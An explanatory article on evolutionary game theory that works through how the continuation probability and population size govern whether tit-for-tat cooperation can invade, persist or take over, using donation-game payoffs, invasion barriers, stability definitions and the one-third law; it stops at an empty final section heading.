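# How the discount factor and population size shape the evolution of cooperation and fairness in repeated games

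## What do the discount factor and the population size stand for?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else is doing. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in the 1970s to explain why fighting animals often hold back, and researchers have since applied it to bacteria, lizards and people. A strategy is a rule of behaviour, and a payoff is what the strategy earns in an encounter. Strategies that earn more become more common, and this doesn't require anybody to reason about the game. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes two ways this can happen: successful individuals leave more offspring, who inherit the strategy, or other individuals imitate the successful ones.

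Much of the theory concerns partners who may meet again. A partner can return help only if another meeting takes place. The discount factor, δ, is the probability that another round follows the current one. The population size, N, is the number of individuals among whom strategies spread, not the number who play one game together. It determines how much luck, relative to payoffs, affects which strategies spread.

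The effects of the discount factor and population size are hard to predict. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) found that large populations can reach full cooperation in repeated games where small ones tend to fail. A higher δ, the chance of another round, usually helps cooperation too. But *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) modelled repeated bargaining over how to divide a good, and found that fair division stayed common in the long run when δ was below a critical value.

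### Cooperation and fairness

In this literature, cooperating means paying a cost so that someone else benefits. The donation game models this with two players. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost c that gives the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. If b is 3 and c is 1, each player gains 2 when both pay and nothing when neither does. When only one pays, that player loses 1 and the other, who has defected, gains 3.

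The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. By convention, R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The dilemma arises because T > R > P > S. Since T exceeds R and P exceeds S, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but since R exceeds P, both earn more when they both cooperate than when they both defect. In the donation game, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

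In the donation game, a cooperator gives up the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. In other prisoner's dilemmas the two amounts can differ. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so a cooperator gives up 2 against another cooperator and 1 against a defector. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, use the values 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 after adding one unit to every payoff. Nowak also points out that in some prisoner's dilemmas, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn more than two who always cooperate. In the donation game, taking turns earns each player an average of (b − c)/2 per round, half of what steady cooperation earns, so a pair can do no better than to always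 cooperate.

Fairness means an equal split of something that both parties want. It is modeled here by the mini-ultimatum game, in which one player offers a high or low share and the other demands a high or low share. Cooperation and fairness can each occur without the other. If one player always helps and the other never does, the helper loses 1 every round while the other gains 3. If neither ever helps, they end up equal, but with nothing. Each act of help in the donation game adds b − c to the pair's total, whereas moving from an unequal division to an equal one adds nothing, because one side gains only what the other gives up. A rule that favors cooperation may therefore do nothing for fairness.

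### The repeated game and the two readings of δ

In the repeated game the same two players meet again with probability δ after every round. They are certain to play round 1, they reach round 2 with probability δ, and in general they reach round k with probability δ^(k−1). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of rounds:

n = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

The average game lasts 2 rounds when δ is 0.5, 10 rounds when δ is 0.9, and 100 rounds when δ is 0.99. Game lengths vary widely around these averages. At δ = 0.9, one game in ten ends after a single round, and about 35 per cent last more than ten rounds.

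Uncertainty about when the game will end matters in its own right. Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs* what rational players do when they know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because nobody can reward or punish them afterwards. Since both can foresee this, their choices in the round before cannot influence the future either, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With a constant δ, players never know which round is the last. However long they have been playing, they can expect the same number of further rounds as at the start.

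Economists also use δ for impatience. A payoff next year is worth less than the same payoff today to anyone who could have earned interest in the meantime. If p is the chance that the game ends after a round and r is the interest rate per round, Szabó and Fáth give the combined discount factor, which they take from a textbook by Robert Gibbons, as

δ = (1 − p)/(1 + r)

Different situations can then have the same δ. For example, δ is 0.9 with a 10 per cent chance of ending and no interest, with no chance of ending and an interest rate of about 11 per cent, and with a 5 per cent chance of ending and an interest rate of about 5.6 per cent. A player who cares only about the present value of the payoffs has the same incentives in all three cases, but the number of rounds played averages 10 in the first and 20 in the third, and has no limit in the second. The formula 1/(1 − δ) therefore gives the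 expected number of rounds only if r is zero.

Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, suggest that firms in a market with high turnover face something like a random ending, while long-lived political parties are better thought of as discounting the future. The two readings of δ are equivalent in theory, but the participants in their experiments responded to them slightly differently. Evolutionary models generally treat δ as the chance of another round, which makes n an actual number of meetings.

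### Three strategies and what they earn

A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move for every history of play. Much of the theory relies on three simple strategies. AllD always defects and AllC always cooperates. Tit-for-tat, or TFT, cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's last move.

To compare their payoffs, modellers multiply the payoff of each round by the probability of reaching it, add up the results, and multiply the sum by (1 − δ). The last step turns the expected total into an average per round, which puts games of any length on the same scale as a single round. Take b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Two TFT players cooperate throughout and each earn 2 per round over an expected 10 rounds, for a total of 20 and an average of 2. When AllD meets TFT, AllD gains 3 and TFT loses 1 in the first round, then both defect and earn nothing. Their averages are 0.3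 and −0.1 respectively. In the other pairings, the same outcome repeats every round.

| Average payoff per round to… | against AllC | against TFT | against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| TFT | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| AllD | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In general, AllD averages (1 − δ)b against TFT, and TFT averages −(1 − δ)c against AllD. Both payoffs come from the first round, the only one in which TFT cooperates, so they move toward zero as δ rises and the game gets longer. At δ = 0.5 they would be 1.5 and −0.5. The payoffs between AllC and AllD do not depend on δ, because AllC cooperates in every round whatever its opponent does.

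### Infinite populations

The table describes pairs. The fate of a strategy in a population also depends on whom its users meet, and the usual starting point is a well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to interact. If the population is so large that chance averages out, the standard description is the replicator equation. For a strategy with share x and average payoff π, in a population whose overall average payoff is ⟨π⟩, the share changes at the rate

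dx/dt = x(π − ⟨π⟩)

A strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. With only two strategies, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂), so the direction of change depends on the sign of the payoff difference. Between AllC and AllD the difference is −1 in every mixture, because cooperators always bear the cost of helping and both strategies receive the same help on average. AllC therefore declines from any starting point. For TFT and AllD, the direction depends on the mixture. If 1 per cent of the population plays TFT, TFT averages about −0.08 and AllD about 0, so TFT shrinks. At 10 per cent, TFT averages 0.11 and AllD 0.03, so TFT grows, because TFT players meet each other often enough to make up for their first-round losses against AllD.

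Two definitions of stability go with this picture. Write π(X, Y) for the payoff of X against Y. A resident strategy X is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if rare mutants of every other kind do strictly worse. Rare mutants meet almost only residents, so the first comparison is between π(X, X) and π(Y, X), and X is safe if the former is larger. If the two are equal, the rare meetings with mutants decide, and X must then earn more against Y than Y earns against itself. A neutrally stable strategy meets a weaker demand: no rare mutant may do better, but some may do equally well. (A Nash equilibrium, the basic concept of classical game theory, requires only that nobody can gain by switching alone, and so looks at the first comparison and ignores the second.)

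Of the three strategies in the table, AllC fails every test, because AllD earns 3 against it and AllC earns only 2 against itself. AllD is an ESS, because it earns 0 against itself, while AllC would earn −1 against it and TFT −0.1. In a population of TFT players, TFT earns 2 and a rare AllD earns 0.3. But AllC and TFT earn the same in every pairing of the two, so TFT is only neutrally stable.

These conclusions hold when players can choose from only three strategies. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) recall a result of Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein that no strategy is an ESS once players may use any rule. For example, a mutant that defects first and then copies its partner will never see a cooperative move to copy in a population of AllD players. It therefore always defects and earns the same payoff as they do, so selection cannot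 remove it.

### Finite populations

The better strategy does not always win in real populations, because they are finite. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that even if two types have the same fitness, one of them will eventually take over. The most common model of this is the Moran process. In each step one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, so the population size N stays constant. Traulsen and Hauert compare the choice of the parent to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger fields. The process can also describe cultural change, in which case a random individual decides to change its behaviour and uses the same wheel to pick a teacher.

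Fitness in the Moran process is 1 − w + wπ, where π is the average payoff and w is the selection strength. At w = 0, the game has no effect on fitness, and the composition of the population changes at random. As w rises, payoffs affect fitness more. Since fitness must stay positive, negative payoffs limit how large w can be, and some modellers use e^(wπ) instead. Other models replace births and deaths with pairwise comparison, in which an individual copies a role model with a probability that rises with how far the role model's payoff exceeds its own. In one common version, at a selection strength of 1, the individual has an 88 per cent chance of copying a role model whose payoff is 2 units higher and a 12 per cent chance of copying one whose payoff is 2 units lower.

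The central quantity for finite populations is the fixation probability, ρ, the chance that the descendants or imitators of a single mutant take over completely. Traulsen and Hauert derive it as follows. Let φ(j) be the chance of a takeover when there are j mutants, so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. From j mutants the process can go up by one, go down by one or stay, and φ(j) must equal the average of φ over these possibilities. It follows that the gain from having one more mutant at j is γ(j) times the gain one step earlier, where γ(j) is the chance of a step down divided by the chance of a step up. All the gains together must add up to 1, which gives

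ρ = 1/(1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N−1))

In the Moran process, γ(j) is the fitness of a resident divided by the fitness of a mutant. If payoffs make no difference, as with an AllC mutant among TFT players, every γ is 1, the denominator is a sum of N ones, and ρ is 1/N. Selection favours a replacement if ρ is above this benchmark and opposes the replacement if ρ is below it.

An AllC mutant among AllD players illustrates the effect of N. With w = 0.1 and N = 4, a cooperator's fitness is 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 when one, two and three cooperators are present, and a defector's is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The formula gives ρ ≈ 0.18, against a benchmark of 0.25, so the cooperator takes over almost one time in five even though selection opposes it. In a population of 100, the benchmark is 0.01 and ρ falls to about three in a million. The cooperator's chances are worse in the larger population even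 though its payoff disadvantage is smaller. Individuals don't play against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. The payoff gap is therefore c + b/(N − 1), which is 2 units when N = 4 and 1.03 when N = 100. But taking over a population of 100 requires a net gain of 99 places, whereas taking over a population of four requires only three, which a short run of luck can supply.

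*Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* shows that if w stays fixed while N grows without limit, the random part of the Moran process vanishes and leaves a replicator equation. But when w is so small that N times w is well below 1, even a population of thousands drifts almost as if payoffs did not matter.

The scale of the payoffs matters in finite populations. Multiplying every payoff by ten only speeds up change under the replicator equation, but it strengthens selection in the Moran process. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues use total payoffs over n rounds, while García and Traulsen use averages per round, so a given selection strength w does not mean the same thing in both. The symbol for selection strength also varies, with García and Traulsen using β and *Public goods games on any population structure* using δ.

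## How likely must another round be for reciprocity to be stable in a very large population?

In a very large population of TFT players, a few mutants spread if they earn more against TFT players than TFT players earn against one another. Whether any mutant can do this depends on δ, because TFT players can retaliate against a defection only if another round takes place.

### Two ways to exploit tit-for-tat

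AllD is the simplest mutant to check. It gets T from TFT in the first round and P in every later round, because TFT then defects too. Its average per round is (1 − δ)T + δP. Two TFT players earn R throughout, so AllD does no better than they do if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which means δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Bendor and Swistak (2001) calculate in *The Evolution of Norms* that the threshold is 1/2 when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the donation game, T − R is c and T − P is b, so the threshold is c/b. If b is 3 and c is 1, the probability of another round must be at least one third. At that minimum, games last only 1.5 rounds on average.

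Below this threshold, no other reciprocal strategy could make steady cooperation an equilibrium either, because the harshest punishment for a defector is defection in every later round, and TFT already does that to AllD.

A second mutant defects and cooperates by turns. TFT copies each move one round late, so the two players take turns exploiting each other, and the mutant goes first. In each pair of rounds the mutant gets T and then, if the game goes on, S. Two TFT players get R both times. The mutant therefore does no better than they do if

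R + δR ≥ T + δS, which means δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

With the same payoffs, this threshold is 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, AllD averages 2.6 against TFT, less than the 3 that the residents earn, but the alternating mutant averages 3.125 and spreads.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod derived both conditions and showed that together they are enough to make TFT stable. TFT reacts only to its opponent's last move, so the opponent is always in one of two situations: TFT is about to cooperate, or TFT is about to defect. The opponent's best move in each situation is the same every time that situation recurs. A mutant that gains by defecting when TFT is about to cooperate will face defection in the next round. It must then either keep defecting, as AllD does, or cooperate to restore TFT's cooperation, which produces the alternation.

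The second condition comes from a weakness of TFT in particular. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects forever, so the alternating mutant can exploit it only once. With the payoffs above, grim trigger needs only δ ≥ 1/2 to be stable.

In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/b. Whatever a player did before, each act of help against TFT costs c now and brings b in the next round if there is one, an expected return of δb. If δb exceeds c, every defection lowers the player's expected payoff, whether the player defects once, many times in a row or every other round. The thresholds differ for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector.

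When δ is exactly c/b, AllD and TFT earn the same against TFT players. AllD still does better overall, because in its rare meetings with other AllD mutants it earns 0, while a TFT player would lose the cost of cooperating in the first round. TFT therefore resists AllD in an evolving population only if δ is greater than c/b.

### Why stability does not explain how cooperation starts

AllD passes the same kind of test at every value of δ. Cooperating with AllD lowers a player's own payoff and never brings anything in return, however long the game lasts, so no strategy earns more against AllD than AllD itself does.

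Many other outcomes are possible too. Under the version of the folk theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, any frequency of mutual cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent occurs in some equilibrium of the repeated game. García and van Veelen point out that repetition can sustain both cooperative and non-cooperative strategies. A high δ therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that a population will reach it.

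Where the population ends up depends on where it starts. Consider a mixture in which a share x plays TFT and the rest play AllD, and compare what the two strategies earn in the donation game. In the first round, both receive b from every TFT player they meet, but a TFT player also pays c. In later rounds, only pairs of TFT players earn anything, and each of them gains b − c per round. Since the game lasts n rounds on average, there are n − 1 later rounds to expect. TFT is ahead if

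x(b − c)(n − 1) > c

The expected number of later rounds, n − 1, equals δ/(1 − δ). Substituting this gives the invasion barrier, the share above which TFT grows and below which it shrinks:

x* = c(1 − δ)/((b − c)δ)

The barrier falls as the game gets longer because TFT pays its entry cost once, while the gains from mutual cooperation accumulate. For b = 3 and c = 1 it takes these values:

| δ | Expected rounds (n) | Invasion barrier of TFT against AllD (x*) |
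|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 |

At the stability threshold of one third, the barrier is 1, so TFT can't win from any mixture. Just above the threshold, TFT is stable, but it persists only in a population that already consists almost entirely of reciprocators. Most of the drop in the barrier comes early, from the whole population at 1.5 expected rounds to a sixth of it at 4.

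A smaller benefit of cooperation, b, also raises the barrier. If b is 1.5, the barrier at δ = 0.9 is 0.22, four times as high as in the table.

Nowak and colleagues give the corresponding formula for any payoffs. The barrier is AllD's lead over TFT when both face AllD, divided by the sum of that lead and TFT's lead over AllD when both face TFT. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and 10 expected rounds, AllD scores 10 and TFT scores 9 against AllD, while TFT scores 30 and AllD scores 14 against TFT. The barrier is therefore 1/(1 + 16), or about 0.059.

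A barrier of one half has a name of its own. If x* is below 1/2, TFT is risk-dominant over AllD, which means that TFT is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner equally likely to play either. Setting the formula below 1/2 and solving for δ gives

δ > 2c/(b + c)

For b = 3 and c = 1, TFT becomes stable at δ = 1/3 and risk-dominant at δ = 1/2. Risk dominance also means that TFT wins from more than half of all possible starting mixtures. (In finite populations under weak selection, a barrier of one third turns out to be the important one.)

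But even a very low barrier stops the first reciprocators. Whenever δ is below 1, x* is above zero, and a few mutants in a very large population have a share close to zero. Their share is therefore below x*, and under the replicator equation they always die out.

### Clusters of reciprocators

The barrier depends on individuals meeting at random. Reciprocators who live near one another, or who are related, may meet each other far more often than they would by chance. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, published in *Science* in 1981, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that such a cluster can invade a population of defectors even if it makes up a negligible part of the whole.

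Suppose that a fraction p of a reciprocator's meetings are with other members of the cluster and the rest are with defectors. For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT averages 2 per round inside the cluster and −0.1 outside it. The defectors hardly ever meet a member of the cluster, so they earn about 0. The cluster grows if

2p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

which holds if p is above 1/21, or a little under 5 per cent. The general condition is p > c(1 − δ)/(b − cδ). At δ = 0.5 it requires 20 per cent of meetings to be within the cluster, compared with an invasion barrier of 50 per cent under random meeting. The requirement is easier to meet partly because the defectors don't profit from the newcomers. In a well-mixed population every defector gets a share of the reciprocators' first-round help, while here almost none of them do.

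AllD mutants in a population of TFT players average 0.3 against the residents but 0 against each other, so clustering lowers their average payoff. This asymmetry favors cooperation because a small group of reciprocators can establish itself among defectors, but not the reverse.

In this argument, reciprocity depends less on δ and more on who meets whom. It can start if something else already brings reciprocators together. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested kinship as one such cause, since relatives who carry the same new gene often live near each other and have an additional reason to help.

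### The dispute over ties

TFT has another problem, which a higher δ doesn't solve. AllC does equally well alongside it, so TFT is only neutrally stable, and AllC may become common by chance. If AllD then arrives, it can exploit many more partners than it could have at the start. This two-step takeover is an example of an indirect invasion.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that the problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that never randomizes. In their example, which Bendor and Swistak retell, two mutants enter a population of TFT players together. The first, tit-for-two-tats, defects only after two defections in a row. The second, suspicious tit-for-tat, plays TFT but defects in the first round.

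Tit-for-two-tats cooperates with TFT in every round, so the two earn the same from each other. They differ only in how they respond to suspicious tit-for-tat. TFT punishes the opening defection, its partner copies the punishment, and the two take turns defecting for the rest of the game. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection, and both players cooperate from the second round on. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT averages about 0.89 against suspicious tit-for-tat, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.7.

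Ignoring the first defection gives a higher payoff than retaliating if δ is above (T − R)/(R − S). This is the same threshold that protects TFT against the alternating mutant, because both cases compare steady cooperation with taking turns defecting. A δ high enough to make an opponent of TFT prefer steady cooperation is also high enough to make TFT's own retaliation a mistake in this situation, so making future rounds more likely can't remove the weakness.

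How much this matters depends on how strategies spread. In a population of 97 per cent TFT, 2 per cent tit-for-two-tats and 1 per cent suspicious tit-for-tat, the average payoffs per round are about 1.989, 1.997 and 1.114 respectively. If everyone imitates the most successful strategy of the previous generation, a case Bendor and Swistak consider, the whole population switches at once from TFT to tit-for-two-tats because of a payoff difference of less than 0.01. Under the replicator equation, TFT and tit-for-two-tats both grow at the expense of suspicious tit-for-tat, because both earn more than the population average of about 1.980.

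Much of the disagreement about whether cooperation is stable comes from different definitions of stability. Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, compares four definitions. All four require that no mutant earn more against the resident strategy than the resident earns against itself. They differ in what else they require when a mutant earns exactly as much.

| Definition | Further demand if there is a tie | Can a strategy meet it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma? |
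|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's collective stability | None | Yes |
| Bendor and Swistak's condition, which is neutral stability | The resident earns at least as much against the mutant as the mutant earns against itself | Yes, at any level of cooperation |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition | The resident earns at least as much as the mutant against every third strategy | No, once δ is high enough |
| Maynard Smith's ESS | The resident earns strictly more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself | No |

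Kuhn also states that Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition is equivalent to surviving any small mixture of invaders under every rule by which successful strategies might spread, and that Bendor and Swistak's is equivalent to surviving such mixtures under the replicator equation. TFT can therefore meet the second condition and fail the first. Researchers kept proving versions of the negative result for some 15 years, according to the abstract of *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, but these proofs concern the stricter definitions.

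Occasional mistakes can break the ties. If players sometimes defect by accident, AllC and TFT no longer behave alike, because TFT retaliates and AllC doesn't. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be an ESS, provided that it is the best reply to itself after every possible history of play. TFT doesn't meet this condition at high δ, because two TFT players take turns defecting after an accidental defection, and the injured player would do better not to retaliate. AllD does meet it, because defecting is the best reply to AllD after any history. In theory, mistakes therefore make defection more stable without helping TFT, although more forgiving variants of TFT may benefit.

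### How large an invasion can a strategy survive?

In papers published in 1995 and 1997, Bendor and Swistak took a different approach, asking how common each of many neutrally stable strategies must be before it can resist invaders. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), they call this share the minimal stabilizing frequency and prove that, under a standard evolutionary dynamic, it is lowest for strategies that cooperate until provoked and then retaliate. The less cooperation a strategy achieves with its own kind, the larger the share it needs, and strategies of pure defection need the most.

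At δ = 0.9 in the example with b = 3 and c = 1, TFT recovers from an invasion by AllD if it keeps more than 5.6 per cent of the population, whereas AllD recovers from an invasion by TFT only if it keeps more than 94.4 per cent. Both are stable against a few mutants, but the disturbance needed to turn a cooperative population into a defecting one is about 17 times as large as the disturbance needed to do the reverse.

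TFT may still be vulnerable at 5.6 per cent to strategies other than AllD. AllD is a weak invader because AllD players earn nothing from each other. A more dangerous mutant defects in the first round to identify itself. If its partner also defected, it cooperates from then on, and otherwise it keeps defecting. These mutants always defect against TFT, as AllD does, but cooperate with each other after the first round.

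At δ = 0.9, they average 1.8 among themselves and 0.3 against TFT, while TFT averages 2 against itself and −0.1 against them. TFT then needs a share of about 53 per cent. For any b, c and δ, the barrier against this mutant is

(1 + x*)/2

where x* is the barrier against AllD. As δ approaches 1, x* falls to zero but the new barrier falls only to one half. Longer games eliminate the cost of TFT's first move. They don't eliminate the advantage of belonging to the larger group, since each group now cooperates internally and refuses to cooperate with the other.

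No other invaders, alone or in combination, can push the limit above one half under the replicator equation. In very long games, TFT and its opponent end up with practically the same average payoff, because TFT is never exploited more than once without getting its own back. Call the average payoff in these mixed meetings v. Invaders can average at most b − c among themselves, which is what TFT players earn from each other. TFT therefore beats the average invader if

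x(b − c) + (1 − x)v > xv + (1 − x)(b − c)

This is true for every x above 1/2 whenever v is below b − c. If v equals b − c, the invaders cooperate fully with TFT and can't outscore it on average. So the barrier of 0.056 and the limit of one half are compatible. The first applies when AllD is the only possible invader, and the second is a guarantee against all invaders in very long games.

The guarantee covers only TFT's score against the invaders' average, so a single invader can still outscore TFT, as tit-for-two-tats did. Under a rule such as imitating the winner, one such invader is enough to destabilize the population. *The Evolution of Norms* shows that, at high δ, no pure strategy is stable under all such rules if it reacts only to what its own partner has done to it. Bendor and Swistak therefore turn to strategies that also respond to how players treat others.

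The main example, conformity, starts by regarding everyone as a friend. Players remain friends only while they cooperate with all other friends and defect against all foes. A tit-for-two-tats player would soon become a foe, because it continues to cooperate with a suspicious tit-for-tat player who has defected against a friend. Conformity thus punishes those who tolerate defectors, which removes the advantage that tit-for-two-tats had over tit-for-tat.

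With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Bendor and Swistak find that strategies of this kind need a share of two thirds as δ approaches 1. The share must exceed one half because the resident now has to outscore each individual invader. In the worst case, one invader gets 5 in every round by exploiting other invaders, while the resident gets only 1 from them. The same invader gets 1 against residents, who get 3 from each other. If x is the residents' share, the resident is ahead when 3x + (1 − x) exceeds x + 5(1 − x), which requires x to be above 2/3. The greater security also requires people to find out what happens in games they do not play, which TFT does not require. Bendor and Swistak consider this most realistic in small communities, where gossip travels well and people are likely to meet again.

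## Can a single reciprocator take over a finite population of defectors?

Under the replicator equation, the first TFT players among defectors always die out, because their share lies below the invasion barrier. In a population of N individuals, a single TFT player starts with a share of 1/N, and a few lucky births can carry its descendants past the barrier. In 2004, Nowak and colleagues worked out when these descendants take over the population more often than they would by chance alone. They found that selection can favour the takeover even though the first TFT player earns less than the defectors around it, provided δ is high enough, and that the δ required depends on N.

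### Behind at first, ahead later

Write a₁₁ for what TFT earns against TFT, a₁₂ for what TFT earns against AllD, a₂₁ for what AllD earns against TFT and a₂₂ for what AllD earns against AllD. When i members of the population play TFT, the average payoffs of TFT and AllD are

F(i) = [a₁₁(i − 1) + a₁₂(N − i)]/(N − 1)

G(i) = [a₂₁i + a₂₂(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1)

In the Moran process these give TFT the fitness f(i) = 1 − w + wF(i) and AllD the fitness g(i) = 1 − w + wG(i). The general formula for the fixation probability then becomes

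ρ = 1/(1 + g(1)/f(1) + [g(1)g(2)]/[f(1)f(2)] + …)

where the last product runs over all stages from 1 to N − 1. Each ratio compares the two strategies at one stage of the takeover. A ratio above 1 means that defectors are ahead at that stage, which makes the sum larger and ρ smaller. Early stages count for more than late ones, because the ratio for stage 1 appears in every product and the ratio for stage N − 1 only in the last.

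Take a population of three with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and w = 0.1. A lone TFT player has a fitness of 0.89, against 0.915 for each defector. If TFT replaces one defector, the two TFT players each have a fitness of 0.995 and the remaining defector has 0.93. The ratios of defector to TFT fitness in these two stages are 1.028 and 0.935, and their cumulative products are 1.028 and 0.961. The fixation probability ρ is therefore 1/(1 + 1.028 + 0.961), or 0.335. This is slightly above the neutral benchmark of 1/3 because TFT's advantage in the second stage outweighs its disadvantage in the first.

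In a finite population, whether a lone mutant has a higher fitness than the residents must be checked separately from whether its chance of taking over exceeds 1/N, because the answers can differ. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) count eight possible combinations for a pair of strategies, whereas the replicator equation has only three typical outcomes: one strategy dominates, both coexist, or each is stable against the other.

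### The one-third law

The exact formula is hard to solve for N or δ, but it becomes simple when selection is weak. For small w, the ratio at stage i is roughly 1 − w[F(i) − G(i)], and multiplying such ratios amounts to adding up the payoff differences. The difference at stage i appears in N − i of the products, so ρ exceeds 1/N if

(N − 1)[F(1) − G(1)] + (N − 2)[F(2) − G(2)] + … + 1·[F(N − 1) − G(N − 1)] > 0

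Inserting the payoffs gives the condition that Nowak and colleagues derived:

a₁₁(N − 2) + a₁₂(2N − 1) > a₂₁(N + 1) + a₂₂(2N − 4)

In a large population, the small constants stop mattering and the condition reduces to a₁₁ + 2a₁₂ > a₂₁ + 2a₂₂. For two strategies that are each stable against the other, this is the same as

x* < 1/3

By the one-third law, a single mutant whose invasion barrier is below one third takes over a large population more often than a neutral mutant would.

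The one-third comes from the weights N − i, which fall linearly as the mutants become more common. Plotted against the mutants' share, the weights form a triangle that is tallest at 0 and has its centre of gravity one third of the way along its base. The payoff difference is also linear in the share, so its weighted average equals its value at a share of one third.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain why the weights take this form. They follow a neutral mutant's descendants until they die out or take over, and count only the steps that change the number of mutants. An average of 2(N − j)/N of these steps start from a population with j mutants. With N = 100, the average is 1.98 steps at one mutant, 1 at 50 and 0.02 at 99. Most lineages die out early, and only one in j reaches j members. The average falls only gradually as j rises because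 the few lineages that grow to an intermediate size fluctuate there for a long time.

Over all these steps, both mutants and residents meet residents about twice as often as they meet mutants. The coefficients in the condition are the numbers of these meetings. In a population of three, a mutant's coefficients are 1 for meetings with other mutants and 5 for meetings with residents, so one in six of its meetings is with another mutant. This fraction rises toward one in three as N grows.

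The law also simplifies testing. Measuring a fixation probability of about one in a thousand would take thousands of repeated invasions. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that one can instead set up a large population in which a third use the new strategy and see whether it does better than the resident strategy.

### How long the game must last

TFT and AllD meet the condition if the game is long enough. For general payoffs, Nowak (2006), in *Games in Finite Populations*, gives the minimum as

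n > [T(N + 1) + P(N − 2) − S(2N − 1)]/[(R − P)(N − 2)]

The table lists the minimum from this formula, and the corresponding value of δ, for the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Population size (N) | Minimum rounds, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Minimum δ | Minimum rounds, donation game | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.905 | 8.5 | 0.882 |
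| 4 | 6.75 | 0.852 | 5.5 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 3.94 | 0.746 | 3.25 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 3.08 | 0.675 | 2.56 | 0.610 |
| Very large | 3 | 0.667 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

With only two individuals, no game is long enough for selection to favor a single reciprocator. The required length falls mostly as the population grows from three to ten, and it hardly changes beyond 100.

In the donation game, the large-population threshold follows from setting the invasion barrier c(1 − δ)/((b − c)δ) below 1/3:

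δ > 3c/(b + 2c)

This condition is stricter than the thresholds for stability and for risk dominance. *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) places another condition between those two, that selection should oppose the replacement of TFT by AllD, which requires the barrier to be below two thirds.

| What is true above the threshold | Barrier | Threshold for δ | Value for b = 3, c = 1 | Expected rounds |
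|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT resists a few AllD mutants in an infinite population | x* < 1 | c/b | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| An AllD mutant replaces TFT with a probability below 1/N | x* < 2/3 | 3c/(2b + c) | 3/7 | 1.75 |
| A TFT mutant replaces AllD more often than the reverse | x* < 1/2 | 2c/(b + c) | 1/2 | 2 |
| A TFT mutant replaces AllD with a probability above 1/N | x* < 1/3 | 3c/(b + 2c) | 3/5 | 2.5 |

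The last three rows assume weak selection and a large population. At δ = 0.4, TFT is stable against AllD in an infinite population, but selection favours AllD replacing TFT in a large finite one. When δ is between 3/7 and 3/5, selection opposes replacement in both directions, so whichever strategy is established tends to stay. Selection favours TFT replacing AllD only when δ is above 3/5.

In this example, the game must last one round longer on average for selection to favour TFT's takeover than for TFT to survive. The gap widens when cooperation is less profitable. With b = 1.5, the game must last 3 expected rounds for TFT to be stable and 7 for selection to favour its takeover.

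### Why medium-sized populations are best

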